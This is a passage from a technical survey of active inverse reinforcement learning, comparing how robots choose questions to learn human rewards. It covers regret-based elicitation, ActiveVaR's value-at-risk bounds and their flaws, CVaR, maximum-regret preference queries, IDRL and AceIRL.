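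Other researchers had already used risk to choose questions, though not in inverse reinforcement learning. Delage and Mannor's *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration* (2007) proposed a percentile criterion for planning with an uncertain model. It also proposed choosing which rewards to ask about by estimating the value of a noisy observation of each. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) describes percentile planning as NP-hard and approximates it, but Mannor notes that the exact problem is tractable when only the rewards are uncertain and their distribution is Gaussian.

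Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, used the worst-case loss. Their program has no probability distribution over rewards, only a set of rewards that are still possible, usually an upper and a lower limit for each state and action. The maximum regret of a policy π is its largest loss under any reward R in the set:

MR(π) = max over R of [V(best policy for R, R) − V(π, R)].

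The program looks for the policy with the smallest maximum regret. If that regret is δ, no other policy can do better by more than δ under any of the possible rewards.

Most earlier work on imprecisely known decision processes had instead maximised the lowest possible value, a rule called maximin. Suppose a safe action is worth 1 under each of two possible rewards, while another action is worth 0.9 under one and 100 under the other. Maximin selects the safe action because 1 is more than 0.9. But the safe action can be worth up to 99 less than the alternative, which is its maximum regret, while the other action's maximum regret is only 0.1.

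Regan and Boutilier treat the problem as a game in which an adversary picks the reward that makes the policy lose most. The program starts with a few possible rewards and finds the policy with the smallest maximum regret over them. It then searches the whole set of possible rewards for one under which this policy loses more. If it finds one, it adds it to the list and plans again. Otherwise it stops. The search takes the most computation and could be done exactly only for small problems. An approximation that needed less computation gave an average error well under 10 per cent.

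Each question has the form "Is the reward for this action in this state at least b?" The program can rephrase this as a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble, like the questions Chajewska and colleagues used. It sets b halfway between the current limits on that reward, so either answer halves the gap between them.

They compared two ways to choose the state and action to ask about. One picks the pair with the largest gap. The other multiplies each gap by how often the policy with the smallest maximum regret would take that action in that state, or by how often the adversary's best policy would, whichever is larger, and picks the pair with the largest product. A gap of 10 for an action that both policies would take 0.1 times on average scores 1, while a gap of 2 for an action that one of them would take three times on average scores 6. The idea is that a reward neither policy would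 collect cannot affect the maximum regret.

On 20 random problems with 10 states and five actions each, the weighted rule reduced the maximum regret to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, or fewer than two for each of the 50 unknown rewards. By the end of the session, it had reduced the total length of the gaps only to 67.8 per cent of the original. Asking about the largest gap reduced the total length to 15.6 per cent, but the maximum regret fell more slowly. With the weighted rule, the program could thus prove that its policy was optimal while most of the rewards were still very uncertain.

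The result was similar for a simulated computing centre that divided resources between two servers. The program asked about 12 per cent of the 900 combinations of state and action, and maximum regret was almost zero after 200 questions. When the program chose its policy and questions by maximin, it asked about 68 per cent of the combinations and still did worse.

Regan and Boutilier, in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, applied a faster version to a system that guides people with dementia through tasks such as washing their hands. The system can wait, give increasingly intrusive prompts, or call a caregiver. Its reward depends on 12 unknown numbers, such as the penalty for a prompt relative to the penalty for a delay. The caregiver answers questions about these numbers, and the program stops asking once the maximum regret is acceptable. In simulation, it needed about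 12 questions to reduce its upper bound on regret to 20 per cent of the initial level, and about 60 to find the optimal policy.

These methods used the possible loss of the robot's policy to choose questions nine years before Brown and colleagues did. The 2018 claim about risk still holds because it covers only active inverse reinforcement learning, where the robot learns from behaviour. Regan and Boutilier instead asked about the rewards themselves, although they noted that observed behaviour could also narrow the set of possible rewards.

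Their guarantee depends on correct answers, because each answer permanently removes part of the set and a single mistake can rule out the true reward. They left noisy answers to future work. With a Boltzmann-rational expert, by contrast, every action has some probability under every reward, so no answer ever rules a reward out completely. The worst case over the whole set would then never improve, however many questions the robot asked. VaR avoids this by disregarding rewards that have become improbable enough.

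### When tail risk is the wrong target

In the four-state example, asking in C instead of B leaves the expected loss 0.388 higher. Whether this increase is acceptable depends on what the numbers represent and who bears the loss.

If the reward function fully expresses what the person cares about, the −100 already includes how terrible the disaster would be. Giving it extra weight because it is in the tail would count its badness twice. Expected loss is then the natural measure, and EMG picks the best single question. The argument is weaker if the reward is only a rough model, for instance if someone assigned numbers to a broken plate and an injury without thinking about how the two compare.

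Averages also make more sense for a company that sells many robots. Suppose 10,000 households have preferences distributed like the robot's posterior, and each robot can ask one question. Asking in B leaves an average loss of 0.577 per household, and asking in C leaves 0.965. But if all the robots ask in B, about 600 households would have a robot that incurs a loss of 100 whenever it starts in C. The company's total loss is still lower, but that may matter little to those households. Averaging makes less sense for a single hospital robot that could make an irreversible mistake, because there is no large group to average over.

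A robot can also reduce its tail risk without asking any questions. In C, switching to action 2 would lower the 0.95-VaR from 100 to 10 but raise the expected loss in that state from 6 to 9.4. Brown and Niekum illustrate this kind of caution on a small grid, where one demonstration shows that red cells are worse than white ones but not by how much. The most likely reward makes red cells only slightly worse, so the policy for that reward crosses them. Changing the policy one state at a time to lower its 0.99-VaR produces a route that avoids them.

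A policy that is optimal for the mean reward already has some of this caution. In C it would switch to action 2 if the possible disaster were −200 instead of −100, while a policy that is optimal for the most probable reward would not. Brown and colleagues use the most probable reward in their algorithm, so some of the tail risk their questions address comes from this choice of learned policy.

The robot also estimates the tail less accurately than the rest of the posterior. The largest of 100 independent samples exceeds the 0.99-VaR only 63 per cent of the time, and raising this to 95 per cent takes about 300 samples. Markov chain samples are not independent, so the robot needs more of them. The losses also depend on the scale of the candidate rewards, since multiplying a reward by 10 leaves its optimal policy unchanged but makes every loss 10 times as large. Brown and Niekum fix the scale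 by making the absolute values of the feature weights sum to 1. Expected loss also depends on this convention, but a few improbable rewards can determine the tail almost entirely.

Finally, a VaR computed separately for each state ignores how likely the robot is to reach that state. If the chance of starting in C were one in 10,000 instead of one in 20, C's VaR would still be 100 and the robot would still ask about C first, even though the expected loss from C would be only 0.0006, compared with 0.72 from B. Asking about C first makes sense if the robot must be safe wherever it starts, but not if the aim is to serve the person well in the situations that actually arise.

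## Late 2018: asking where the learned policy could lose most

ActiveVaR grew out of Brown and Niekum's method for judging a policy the robot already has, which calculates an upper bound on the policy's loss without knowing the true reward. Brown and colleagues compute that bound separately for each state, and the robot asks the person what to do in the state where it is highest.

### The bound

As described earlier, the robot sorts the policy's losses under N sampled rewards and reports one slightly above the quantile. The position of that loss in the sorted list is

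k = ⌈Nα + z√(Nα(1 − α)) − ½⌉,

where α is the level of the VaR, z is 1.645 for 95 per cent confidence, and the brackets mean rounding up.

About Nα of the samples should lie below the true quantile, so the loss at that position is the natural estimate. But the number varies by chance, and if too many of the sampled losses are small, the estimate is too low. The square-root term moves the position up far enough to make this unlikely. The ½ corrects for using a smooth normal curve to approximate a count.

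In their experiments, Brown and Niekum ran the Markov chain for 10,000 steps, dropped the first 100 and kept every twentieth reward after that, which left 495 rewards. At level 0.95, the bound is the 478th smallest loss, whereas the plain quantile would be the 471st. At level 0.99, the bound is the second largest loss.

A 95 per cent confidence bound on the 0.95-VaR involves two kinds of uncertainty. The 0.95 means that the robot accepts a 5 per cent chance that the person's true reward is one under which it loses more than the VaR. The confidence level covers only the error from estimating the VaR with a limited number of samples. Taking a hundred times as many samples would move the bound from the 96.6th percentile of the sampled losses to the 95.2nd, but only more answers from the person can make the robot less uncertain about the reward.

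The method works for any policy, including one preinstalled on the robot. To test this, Brown and Niekum took the optimal policy for each 9 by 9 grid and replaced its action with a worse one in up to 64 of the 81 cells. After nine demonstrations, the true loss stayed below the bound in more than 95 per cent of trials. After a single demonstration, only the bound at level 0.99 remained reliable as the policies got worse.

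### What the bound takes for granted

The guarantee depends on the prior and the model of the person, and neither percentage accounts for errors in them. To avoid favouring any particular reward, Brown and Niekum use a uniform prior over the feature weights, whose absolute values must add up to 1.

With 48 features, the number Brown and colleagues later used to test ActiveVaR, a uniform prior gives any particular feature a 0.7 per cent chance of carrying more than a tenth of the total weight, and about a one in 750,000 chance of carrying more than a quarter. The robot therefore starts out almost certain that no single feature matters much more than the rest. If the person cares about one thing above all others, such as not hitting anybody, the bound may be too low until the demonstrations reveal that preference.

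The method assumes that the person is a Boltzmann-rational expert with a known beta. As the earlier test with random actions showed, setting beta too high makes the bound too low. Brown and Niekum also found that the posterior could be distorted when some state-action pairs appeared much more often than others, so they removed the duplicates. This is reasonable if the person never errs, but if the person is noisy, it discards the evidence in repeated answers.

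Brown and Niekum (2017) add in *Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration* that this model of the person tends to favour reward functions that also give reward for progress toward the goal. If the true reward comes only at the goal, the sampler may sample similar reward functions too rarely. They leave open which priors and models of the person would give the best bounds.

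### From judging a policy to choosing a question

The same paper uses the bound to decide when a robot has seen enough demonstrations. The person gives them one at a time until the bound on the robot's policy loss falls below a chosen limit. On a small grid with three starting cells, the VaR bounds were below 0.0074 after two demonstrations, in a task where reaching the goal was worth 0.5. An older bound, based on how often the person encounters each feature, required a demonstration from every starting cell. The VaR bound did not require the third because the robot could already work out what to do from that cell.

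In that version, the person still chooses what to demonstrate. ActiveVaR leaves the choice to the robot, which uses action queries as follows:

1. Sample rewards from the posterior.
2. Find the most probable reward and the optimal policy for it. This is the learned policy.
3. For each state s and each sampled reward R, compute the loss from that state onwards, V(best policy for R, R, s) − V(learned policy, R, s).
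4. Take the VaR of these losses in each state.
5. Ask the person what to do in the state with the highest VaR.
6. Add the answer to the data, sample again and find the new learned policy.
7. Stop if the highest VaR in any state is now below a threshold ε. Otherwise, go back to step 3.

The check comes after the question, so the robot always asks at least once. When there are too many states to score, it scores a random sample.

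These scores take little extra computation. The sampler has already solved the decision process for each reward, which gives the first term of the loss. The second term requires evaluating only one policy, the learned one. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the robot can calculate once how often the learned policy will encounter each feature from each state, then multiply those frequencies by the weights of each sampled reward. Unlike EMG and ARC, these scores don't require the robot to simulate the person's answers.

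For a critique query, the robot finds the state with the highest VaR in the same way and shows the person a fixed number of steps that the learned policy would take from there. It then uses the person's labels as ARC does. But ActiveVaR scores only the starting state, so it doesn't account for how informative the labels are likely to be.

### When to stop

The threshold ε is in units of reward, which mean little to most users. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest dividing the loss by the value of the best policy:

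normalised loss = [V(best policy) − V(learned policy)] / V(best policy).

If the best policy is worth 20 and the learned policy 19, the normalised loss is 5 per cent. A user could ask the robot to keep asking questions until it is confident of losing no more than 5 per cent.

The percentage is easier to read, but it depends on where zero is on the reward scale. If the best policy has a value of 1 and the learned policy has a value of 0.5, the normalised loss is 50 per cent. Adding 1 to every reward doesn't change behaviour in a task that never ends. But with a discount factor of 0.9, it adds 10 to both values, and the normalised loss falls to 4.5 per cent.

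The formula fails when the best value is negative, as it often is in tasks where every step carries a penalty. If the best policy is worth −10 and the learned policy −20, the normalised loss is −100 per cent. This is below any positive threshold, so the robot would stop asking even though its policy incurs twice the penalty of the best one. The raw loss avoids this problem because it stays positive, at 10 in this example.

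Brown and colleagues write that they know of no other work with a stopping condition based on an upper bound on performance loss. This may be true of inverse reinforcement learning, but Regan and Boutilier's program already stopped when its maximum regret was low enough. Later work, including *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed stopping conditions further.

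### Grids and critiques

The first tests used action queries on random 8 by 8 grids with 48 features. Although ActiveVaR targets the tail of the loss distribution, it reduced the average policy loss faster than both Active Sampling and random questions. The rewards had almost as many free parameters as the grid had cells, which is close to the setting where Lopes and colleagues found no advantage in choosing questions by policy entropy.

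A small grid with cells of four colours shows how ActiveVaR differs from Active Sampling. After one demonstration, both methods ask first about the same cell in the bottom right corner. Active Sampling then asks about another cell beside a blue one, while ActiveVaR asks about a cell beside a yellow one. Brown and colleagues explain that the robot can't avoid blue from any of the cells on the right. Every route from there includes the penalty for blue, whatever its size, so the robot loses nothing by choosing the wrong route.

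The second test compared critique queries on the same kind of grid, with trajectories of eight steps. ARC reached a lower policy loss than ActiveVaR for the same number of questions, and ActiveVaR did better than trajectories from random starting states. But ARC took more than 14 minutes to choose each question, while ActiveVaR took about a hundredth of a second.

By the exact timings, ActiveVaR was about 86,000 times faster, or nearly five orders of magnitude, but Brown and colleagues report only three in their conclusion and do not explain the difference. One possible reason is that the timings leave out the sampling that every method needs after each answer. Choosing a random question took 0.0015 seconds, which seems too short to include thousands of planning runs. If the sampling took one second, a whole iteration would be about 860 times faster with ActiveVaR, or nearly three orders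 of magnitude.

The conclusion also describes the two methods as comparable in performance, although ARC did better per question. The better choice depends on whether the teacher's time or the robot's is scarce. Fourteen minutes between questions is too long for a lesson, but a robot that asks one question a day could easily spend that long choosing it. Houlsby and colleagues' formula, which takes less computation, might also reduce the difference in computing time.

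ActiveVaR's lead over random critiques was small on these grids. Brown and colleagues suspected that almost any trajectory was informative with so many features and rewards, so they built a grid with sparse features and rewards and only a few informative starting cells. Over ten runs on this grid, ActiveVaR's lead was much larger. On a similar grid with a barrier, where the robot could start anywhere, choosing questions at random took 3.45 times as many demonstrations as ActiveVaR to bring the worst-case loss below 0.01. These results show that the choice of questions can matter a great deal, but the grids were designed to show this.

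### Driving and setting a table

In the driving test, the researchers used a keyboard to steer a simulated car along a three-lane highway, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. They looked at which situations ActiveVaR would ask about after 5, 10 and 20 steps of demonstration. With longer demonstrations, the questions moved towards rarer situations that the driving had not covered. The test had no true reward to measure losses against, so it only illustrates the method.

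The last test includes the vase example from the start of the paper. The robot has to either place a vase in the centre of a table without putting it on any of four other objects, or put a spoon into a bowl among six distracting objects. Its reward is a sum of smooth bumps, one centred on each object and nine at fixed points on the table. The weight of each bump is unknown and can be negative, so the robot can learn to place something near one object and away from another.

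Here each question is a whole table layout. The robot generates 50 layouts by moving one object at random and works out where it would place the vase in each. It then measures how far that spot is from the best spot under each sampled reward, and asks for a demonstration in the layout where the 0.95-VaR of this distance is highest. Using distance avoids the problem of units because a user can set the threshold in centimetres. But an error of a given distance counts the same whether the vase ends up on an empty part of the table or on top of a cup.

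In 100 trials with simulated demonstrations, ActiveVaR led to smaller placement errors than random layouts did for both the vase and the spoon. The VaR bound stayed above the largest actual error and came closer to it as the robot received more demonstrations. Brown and colleagues then checked the learned rewards on a real robot arm. They did not compare ActiveVaR with any other active method on this task.

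None of these experiments included EMG as a baseline. Brown and colleagues considered it too computationally demanding for real-time use because it has to evaluate every possible answer in every state. That is a fair practical objection, but EMG was the only earlier criterion that used the learned policy's performance. The experiments therefore show that ActiveVaR improves on policy entropy, without showing whether the improvement comes from using the tail of the loss or simply from using the loss at all.

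Brown's 2020 dissertation, *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, words the claims more carefully than the 2018 paper. The paper calls ActiveVaR the first active method based on the actual performance of the learned policy. The dissertation calls it the first based on risk-aware queries about that performance, and says that existing methods "typically" do not use performance to choose questions. This narrower wording is consistent with EMG being an earlier method that does use performance.

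### A counterexample from 2025

Brown and colleagues want to reduce the worst-case loss with as few questions as possible, and they think asking where VaR is highest approximates this well. Bajgar and colleagues constructed a case where this approximation is not good.

The robot has two decisions to make. In the first state, one action earns 2 and the other −2, and both lead to the second state. In the second state, one action earns 10 and the other −10, and the task ends. The robot knows these amounts but not which action earns which, and all combinations are equally probable. It is equally likely to start in either state. The person answers reliably, and the VaR level is 0.9.

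In the second state, the robot has an even chance of choosing wrongly and losing 20, so the VaR there is 20. Starting from the first state, it has a 25 per cent chance of getting both choices wrong and losing 4 + 20γ, where γ is the discount factor, so the VaR is 4 + 20γ. ActiveVaR therefore asks in the first state whenever γ is greater than 0.8.

The expected regret is 2 + 10γ from the first state and 10 from the second, which gives an average of 6 + 5γ over the two possible starts. Asking in the first state reduces the average to 5 + 5γ, while asking in the second reduces it to 1. The table gives the figures for a discount factor of γ = 0.9.

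| Question | 0.9-VaR before asking | Expected regret afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10.5 |
| First state | 22 | 9.5 |
| Second state | 20 | 1.0 |

The published version of the example contains two errors. It gives the initial expected regret as 6 + 10γ instead of 6 + 5γ. It also gives the two VaR scores as 2 + 10γ and 10, which are the expected losses. The correct quantiles are twice as large, because a wrong choice earns −10 when the right one would have earned +10. Doubling both scores doesn't change their order, so the counterexample still holds.

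The expected losses rank the states in the same order, so the mistake doesn't come from using a quantile. A robot that asked where its expected loss was highest would make the same mistake, and so would one that used CVaR. The mistake arises because the first state's score includes a loss caused by a choice in the second. Bajgar and colleagues point out that scoring each state by its immediate regret would fix this. Immediate regret is what the robot loses through its action in that state if it acts optimally afterwards. Here it would be at most 4 in the first state and 20 in the second. EMG also selects the second state, because it scores each state by the improvement an answer is expected to bring.

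In this example, the mistake wastes only one question. Once the robot knows what to do in the first state, the VaR there falls to 18, so the robot asks in the second. The delay would be longer if another state like the first came before these two, because the robot would ask in all three in order and reach the most important one last. In the earlier example of a corridor with a single action, it would never ask in any state beyond the corridor.

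Critique queries largely avoid the problem. If the robot starts in the first state and shows the person two steps, it gets a label for each. Each state has only two actions, so those labels settle both choices. Vase placement avoids the problem too, because each question there concerns a single decision with no later consequences.

Bajgar and colleagues call ActiveVaR "a strong option" and say that their experiments support this. On 8 by 8 grids where the robot could start in any cell, ActiveVaR performed about as well as the criteria they had designed.

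### What a quantile leaves out

A second weakness does come from the quantile. In state C of the four-state example, a small change in the probability of losing 100 reduced the VaR to zero. The table extends that comparison.

| Probability of losing 100 | Expected loss | 0.95-VaR | 0.95-CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 6 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0 | 80 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 20 |

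Expected loss and CVaR fall gradually as the disaster becomes less likely, while VaR drops to zero at 5 per cent.

The margin for sampling error makes this cutoff less sharp, so whether the robot notices a disaster just below it depends partly on luck. With 495 independent samples, the bound is 100 if at least 18 contain the disaster. This happens about 70 per cent of the time if the disaster's probability is 4 per cent, and about 1 per cent of the time if it is 2 per cent.

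Brown makes the same criticism in his dissertation, writing that VaR ignores rare but catastrophic outcomes. He switches to CVaR for planning but keeps VaR in his chapter on active learning.

The switch would need almost no extra computation, since the robot has already sorted the losses. It does need some care with the definition. The mean of all losses at or above the VaR is correct for continuous distributions. In the row for 4 per cent, however, the VaR is zero, so that mean would cover every case and come to 4. The dissertation uses a formula that also works for samples. Written for a loss Z, it is

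CVaR = min over σ of [σ + E[max(0, Z − σ)] / (1 − α)].

In this row the minimum is at σ = 0, which gives 0.04 × 100 / 0.05 = 80. This is the mean over the worst 5 per cent of cases, four-fifths of which are disasters.

The cutoff also affects the stopping rule, because ActiveVaR checks each state separately. Suppose a robot works in 20 rooms, and its plan has an independent 4 per cent chance of losing 100 in each. The exact 0.95-VaR is zero in every room, so the robot stops asking, although there is a 56 per cent chance that its plan would lose 100 in at least one room. Raising the level to 0.99 would make the robot ask about these rooms, but it would still ignore 200 rooms with a 0.5 per cent chance each, where the chance of at least one such loss is 63 per cent. With CVaR, each room would score 80 in the first case at the 0.95 level and 50 in the second at the 0.99 level, and the robot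 would keep asking.

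## 2019 to 2024: other ways of tying the question to the policy

After ActiveVaR, researchers also considered the policy when choosing other kinds of question, such as comparisons of two paths, ratings and requests for whole demonstrations. Several of the new criteria compare the policies that could still be optimal, without singling out the one the robot would execute now.

### Comparing paths that would be costly to confuse

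In preference learning, the robot shows the person two paths and the person picks the better one. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2020) assumes that the cost of a path is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance to other cars, so the robot only has to learn the weights.

In earlier methods, the robot picked the comparison that would teach it the most about the weights. Wilde and colleagues object that very different weights can lead to the same path. They drew 3,000 random sets of weights for a simulated driving task and found that the errors in the weights varied smoothly, while the errors in the resulting paths took only a few distinct values. In 2019 they had sorted the weights into groups that share an optimal path and picked questions that would rule out as many groups as possible. This method could be slow if every available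 answer ruled out only a few groups. Their 2020 criterion takes into account how bad it would be to mistake one path for another.

Let P be the best path for the weights w₁, let Q be the best path for w₂, and let c(P, w) be the cost of P under the weights w. The regret of P under w₂ is

r(w₁, w₂) = c(P, w₂) / c(Q, w₂).

The score for comparing P with Q adds the regrets in both directions and multiplies them by the posterior probabilities of the weights:

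p(w₁) p(w₂) [r(w₁, w₂) + r(w₂, w₁)].

Suppose a robot can cross a warehouse in 10 seconds through a marked area or take a 15-second detour. If the person does not mind the robot entering the area, the detour takes 1.5 times as long as the shortcut. If entering the area is as bad as a 20-second delay, the shortcut is equivalent to 30 seconds, twice as long as the detour. These two ratios are the regrets for choosing the wrong path, and they add up to 3.5. If each preference has a probability of 0.5, the comparison scores 0.5 × 0.5 × 3.5 = 0.875.

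The printed formula is flawed because it gives a path that loses nothing a regret of 1, not 0. If the probabilities were 0.7 and 0.3, the comparison would score 0.735, but pairing the more probable weights with themselves would score 0.7 × 0.7 × 2 = 0.98, so the robot would show the same path twice. Subtracting 1 from each regret fixes this. The version for the driving tests avoids the problem by using 1 minus a ratio of rewards, but, like the normalised loss of Brown and colleagues, it depends on where zero is on the reward scale.

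Wilde and colleagues compared their criterion, maximum regret, with information gain about the weights in 200 trials of ten questions each. In one task, a mobile robot had to learn 19 weights, 18 of them for areas that a user had marked as desirable or undesirable. With maximum regret, the robot had found the best path in nearly all trials after five questions, and its average path was about 5 per cent worse than the best. With information gain, the average path was still about 15 per cent worse than the best after eight questions. The two methods' estimates were equally far from the true weights. In a driving task with only four features, the two methods found equally good paths, although information gain gave estimates closer to the true weights.

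When confusing two paths would lead to a much worse result, the paths are also easy to tell apart. In the driving task, the simulated person picked the better path with an average probability of 0.94 when the robot chose its questions by maximum regret, and 0.84 when it chose them by information gain.

Cui and Niekum wanted to learn the reward itself partly because it carries over to new environments. Wilde and colleagues tested how well errors in one traffic situation predict errors in others. The correlation was 0.92 for the cost of the path and 0.28 for the weights, so a robot that drove well in one situation tended to drive well in the others even if its weights were wrong. Neither measure predicted anything in the mobile robot's task, where a robot that learns about the areas on one route learns little about those on another.

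The main limit is that the best pair is hard to find exactly, so the robot chooses among paths it has computed in advance. In the driving tests, these paths came from 200 sets of weights. If none of those sets is close to what the person wants, no comparison can reveal that preference. The tests also used only simulated people.

### Asking what separates the policies that could still be optimal

Maximum regret works only for comparisons of complete paths. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) proposed IDRL, a criterion that also works for ratings and comparisons of single states or short clips.

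In their example, a robot collects food for a person and has time for only four steps. It can ask the person to rate a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. Two policies could still be optimal. Both collect the cherry and neither can reach the pear in time, so only the ratings of the apple and the corn affect which policy is better. A robot designed to learn the whole reward function would ask about all four.

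IDRL finds such questions in two steps. It first draws rewards from the posterior and computes a good policy for each, which gives a set of candidates. Write G(π) for the uncertain value of policy π. The robot picks the two candidates whose difference in value is most uncertain,

π₁, π₂ = argmax H(G(π) − G(π′)),

and then asks the question q whose answer y should tell most about that difference:

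q = argmax I(G(π₁) − G(π₂); y).

Here H is entropy and I is mutual information. Lindner and colleagues considered asking for information about which policy is optimal, but this would require a distribution over all possible policies. It would also lead the robot to use questions to distinguish between almost equally good policies.

If the robot's beliefs about the rewards are Gaussian, the first step picks the pair of policies whose difference in reward has the largest variance, and the second asks the question that should reduce this variance most. In the food example, the two policies differ by the reward for the apple minus the reward for the corn. If the four rewards are independent and each has a variance of 1, this difference has a variance of 2. An exact rating of the apple halves the variance to 1, which gives 0.5 bits of information about the difference. A rating of the cherry leaves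 the variance at 2, although reward information gain would score all four foods equally.

IDRL avoids one weakness of EMG. In the earlier example, EMG was zero because no single answer could change the policy. The answer would still give about 0.06 bits of information about which action is worth more, so IDRL would give the question a positive score.

However, the variance does not depend on which policy is ahead or by how much. A pair in which one policy leads by 30, give or take 10, has a larger variance than a pair that is level, give or take 9, even though another question is much more likely to change the decision for the second pair. Drawing the candidates from the posterior limits this problem, since a policy that is almost certainly worse will rarely be drawn.

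In one experiment, a simulated robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, while a simulated person rated clips of movement. The table shows the regret after 20 ratings for two robot bodies, Swimmer and Ant.

| Method | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 11.8 | 15 |
| Reward information gain | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL, candidates updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, candidates computed once | 7.6 | 12 |

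IDRL's questions were first about clips near the starting position, then about clips farther away as the learned policy began to travel further. The other methods' questions covered the whole corridor throughout. As in the study by Wilde and colleagues, the better policy did not always come with a more accurate reward.

Lindner and colleagues also tested maximum regret on the driving task, with a different model of the person's answers. IDRL found a better policy with fewer questions, but it was only slightly ahead of reward information gain. On eight standard control tasks with neural networks, IDRL learned faster on average after 1,400 comparisons, but in a few tasks it did worse than asking random questions.

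IDRL's main practical limit is computation. A run in the corridor took about 40 hours, compared with two or three for the simpler methods. Computing the candidates only once reduced IDRL's time to between 10 and 20 hours. IDRL also learns only what matters in one environment, so a robot that never asked about the pear would not know what to do in a grid where the pear was within reach. Bajgar and colleagues later applied a similar idea to demonstrations by asking for information about the learned policy's errors.

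### When the robot has to travel to its questions

The active methods described so far let the robot ask about any state and assume that it knows the transition probabilities. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) drops both assumptions. The robot has to reach a state before it can find out what the expert would do there, and it learns the transition probabilities as it explores.

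In their illustration, four paths lead to different objects. The expert recommends the path to a carrot. The expert may prefer carrots to treasure, or may prefer treasure but know that it is very hard to reach. To find out which is true, the robot has to explore the paths as well as collect recommendations.

The algorithm, AceIRL, keeps an upper limit on its error about the reward for each action in each state. After n visits at step h of a task with H steps, the limit is

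C = (H − h) Rmax min(1, 2√(2ℓ/n)),

where Rmax is the largest possible reward and ℓ grows slowly with n. By adding up these limits along the states a policy would visit, the robot obtains a limit E on the error in that policy's value. It then chooses its next exploration policy by

π = argmin over π of [max over π̂ of E′(π̂)],

where π̂ ranges over the policies that could still be optimal and E′ is the limit the robot expects to have after exploring with π. It therefore travels to wherever new observations should most reduce its uncertainty about those policies. A simpler greedy version goes where uncertainty is highest now, even if only clearly bad policies would ever go there.

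Lindner and colleagues prove that the number of samples AceIRL needs grows at most as

H⁵ Rmax² S A / ε²,

apart from logarithmic factors, for S states, A actions and a tolerated error of ε. Doubling the length of the task multiplies this by 32. The bound is the same as for a robot that can jump to any state and sample there uniformly. A second, tighter bound applies when the best action in each state is clearly better than the alternatives.

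The proof assumes that the expert is optimal for the true reward, so a reward is possible only if every action the expert ever takes is a best action under it. But a Boltzmann-rational expert takes every action at least occasionally. Only rewards under which all actions are equally good would fit this expert's full policy, so with enough observations the robot would conclude that the choice of action makes no difference.

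The published proof limits the error in the reward by the error in the estimated probability of each action. This step can fail even if the expert chooses at random between equally good actions. Suppose the expert takes one of two such actions a tenth of the time and the robot has not seen it yet. The estimated probability is off by only 0.1, but the robot may believe that this action is far worse than the other. The step holds for an expert who always takes the same action in a given state, as the simulated expert did in the experiments.

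On a version of the four paths, AceIRL needed about 10,800 samples to bring regret below 40 per cent of the gap between the best and worst policies. Random exploration needed 17,800, and the greedy version 24,200. Uniform sampling with the ability to jump to any state needed 1,900, so AceIRL used most of its samples travelling between states. In a small gridworld, it did no better than random exploration. Each sample includes an expert action, and 10,800 questions are too many for a person to answer, although a robot could reuse earlier answers if its expert were perfectly consistent.

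According to Bajgar and colleagues, all theory on the number of samples needed before their 2025 paper assumed a perfectly rational expert. Their result allows for a noisy expert but requires known transition probabilities, so neither it nor the earlier theory covers a noisy expert in an unknown environment.

### Choosing whole demonstrations by action entropy

Kweon, Hwang and Park (2023), in *Trajectory-Based Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Learning from Demonstration*, have the robot request full demonstrations and choose where each one starts. As Bajgar and colleagues present the criterion, the robot first averages the Boltzmann-rational expert's action probabilities over the posterior. Call the result π̄. The score of a starting state s₀ is

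E[Σₜ H(π̄(·|sₜ))],

the expected sum, over the states the expert would pass through, of the entropy of the expert's next action. This is highest where the robot finds the expert's actions hardest to predict.

An action can be hard to predict because the robot doesn't know what the person wants, or because the person has no reason to prefer one action to another. If the four available actions are equally good, a Boltzmann-rational person picks each with probability 0.25, and the entropy of the choice is 2 bits. It stays at 2 bits even if the robot knows the reward exactly, so no demonstration can reduce it.

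Active Sampling scores this state at zero because it measures how much the sampled policies differ, and here each of them gives every action a probability of 0.25. The next table compares the two scores with reward information gain, all in bits, with beta set to 1.

| What the robot knows | Active Sampling | Action entropy | Reward information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four actions are equally good | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
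| Action 1 is better than action 2 by exactly 0.5 | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Action 1 is better by 4 (probability 0.6) or worse by 4 (0.4) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.84 |

Action entropy ranks the four-way tie first, although the robot can learn only from the last state. Action entropy is the first term of Houlsby and colleagues' formula, without the correction for the person's own randomness. Active Sampling has a milder problem with near-ties, as in state A of the four-state example.

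Summing the entropies along a demonstration makes the error larger, because a person who stays where several actions are equally good adds to the score at every step. In one of Bajgar and colleagues' test worlds, every demonstration the robot asked for started in a cell with no exit.

The criterion did better in ordinary grids, at least at first. In *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) tested it on a 7 by 7 grid with a random reward in each cell. It beat random questions early on, then levelled off. They suggest that action entropy tracks information at first, when much of the unpredictability comes from not knowing the reward, but that later most of what remains is the expert's own randomness. In their 8 by 8 grids, progress stopped after about 50 questions.

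The same tests also compared whole demonstrations with action queries. The robot learned more from one demonstration than from one action query, but demonstrations averaged 8.8 steps, and on the random grid it learned even more from as many separately chosen action queries as a demonstration has steps. The choice between them therefore depends on which the person finds easier, demonstrating nine steps in a row or answering nine unrelated questions.

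*Give Me an Example Like This* (2024) presents EARLY, an algorithm that also requests whole demonstrations, for an agent that learns partly by trial and error. EARLY estimates uncertainty over whole trajectories from the agent's current policy instead of from predictions of the expert's actions. It also uses this estimate to decide when to ask.

### Deciding when the robot has seen enough

ActiveVaR stops when its bound on the loss is low enough in every state. Trinh, Chen and Brown developed a stopping rule for the policy as a whole in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. After each demonstration, the robot samples rewards from the posterior and computes, for each one,

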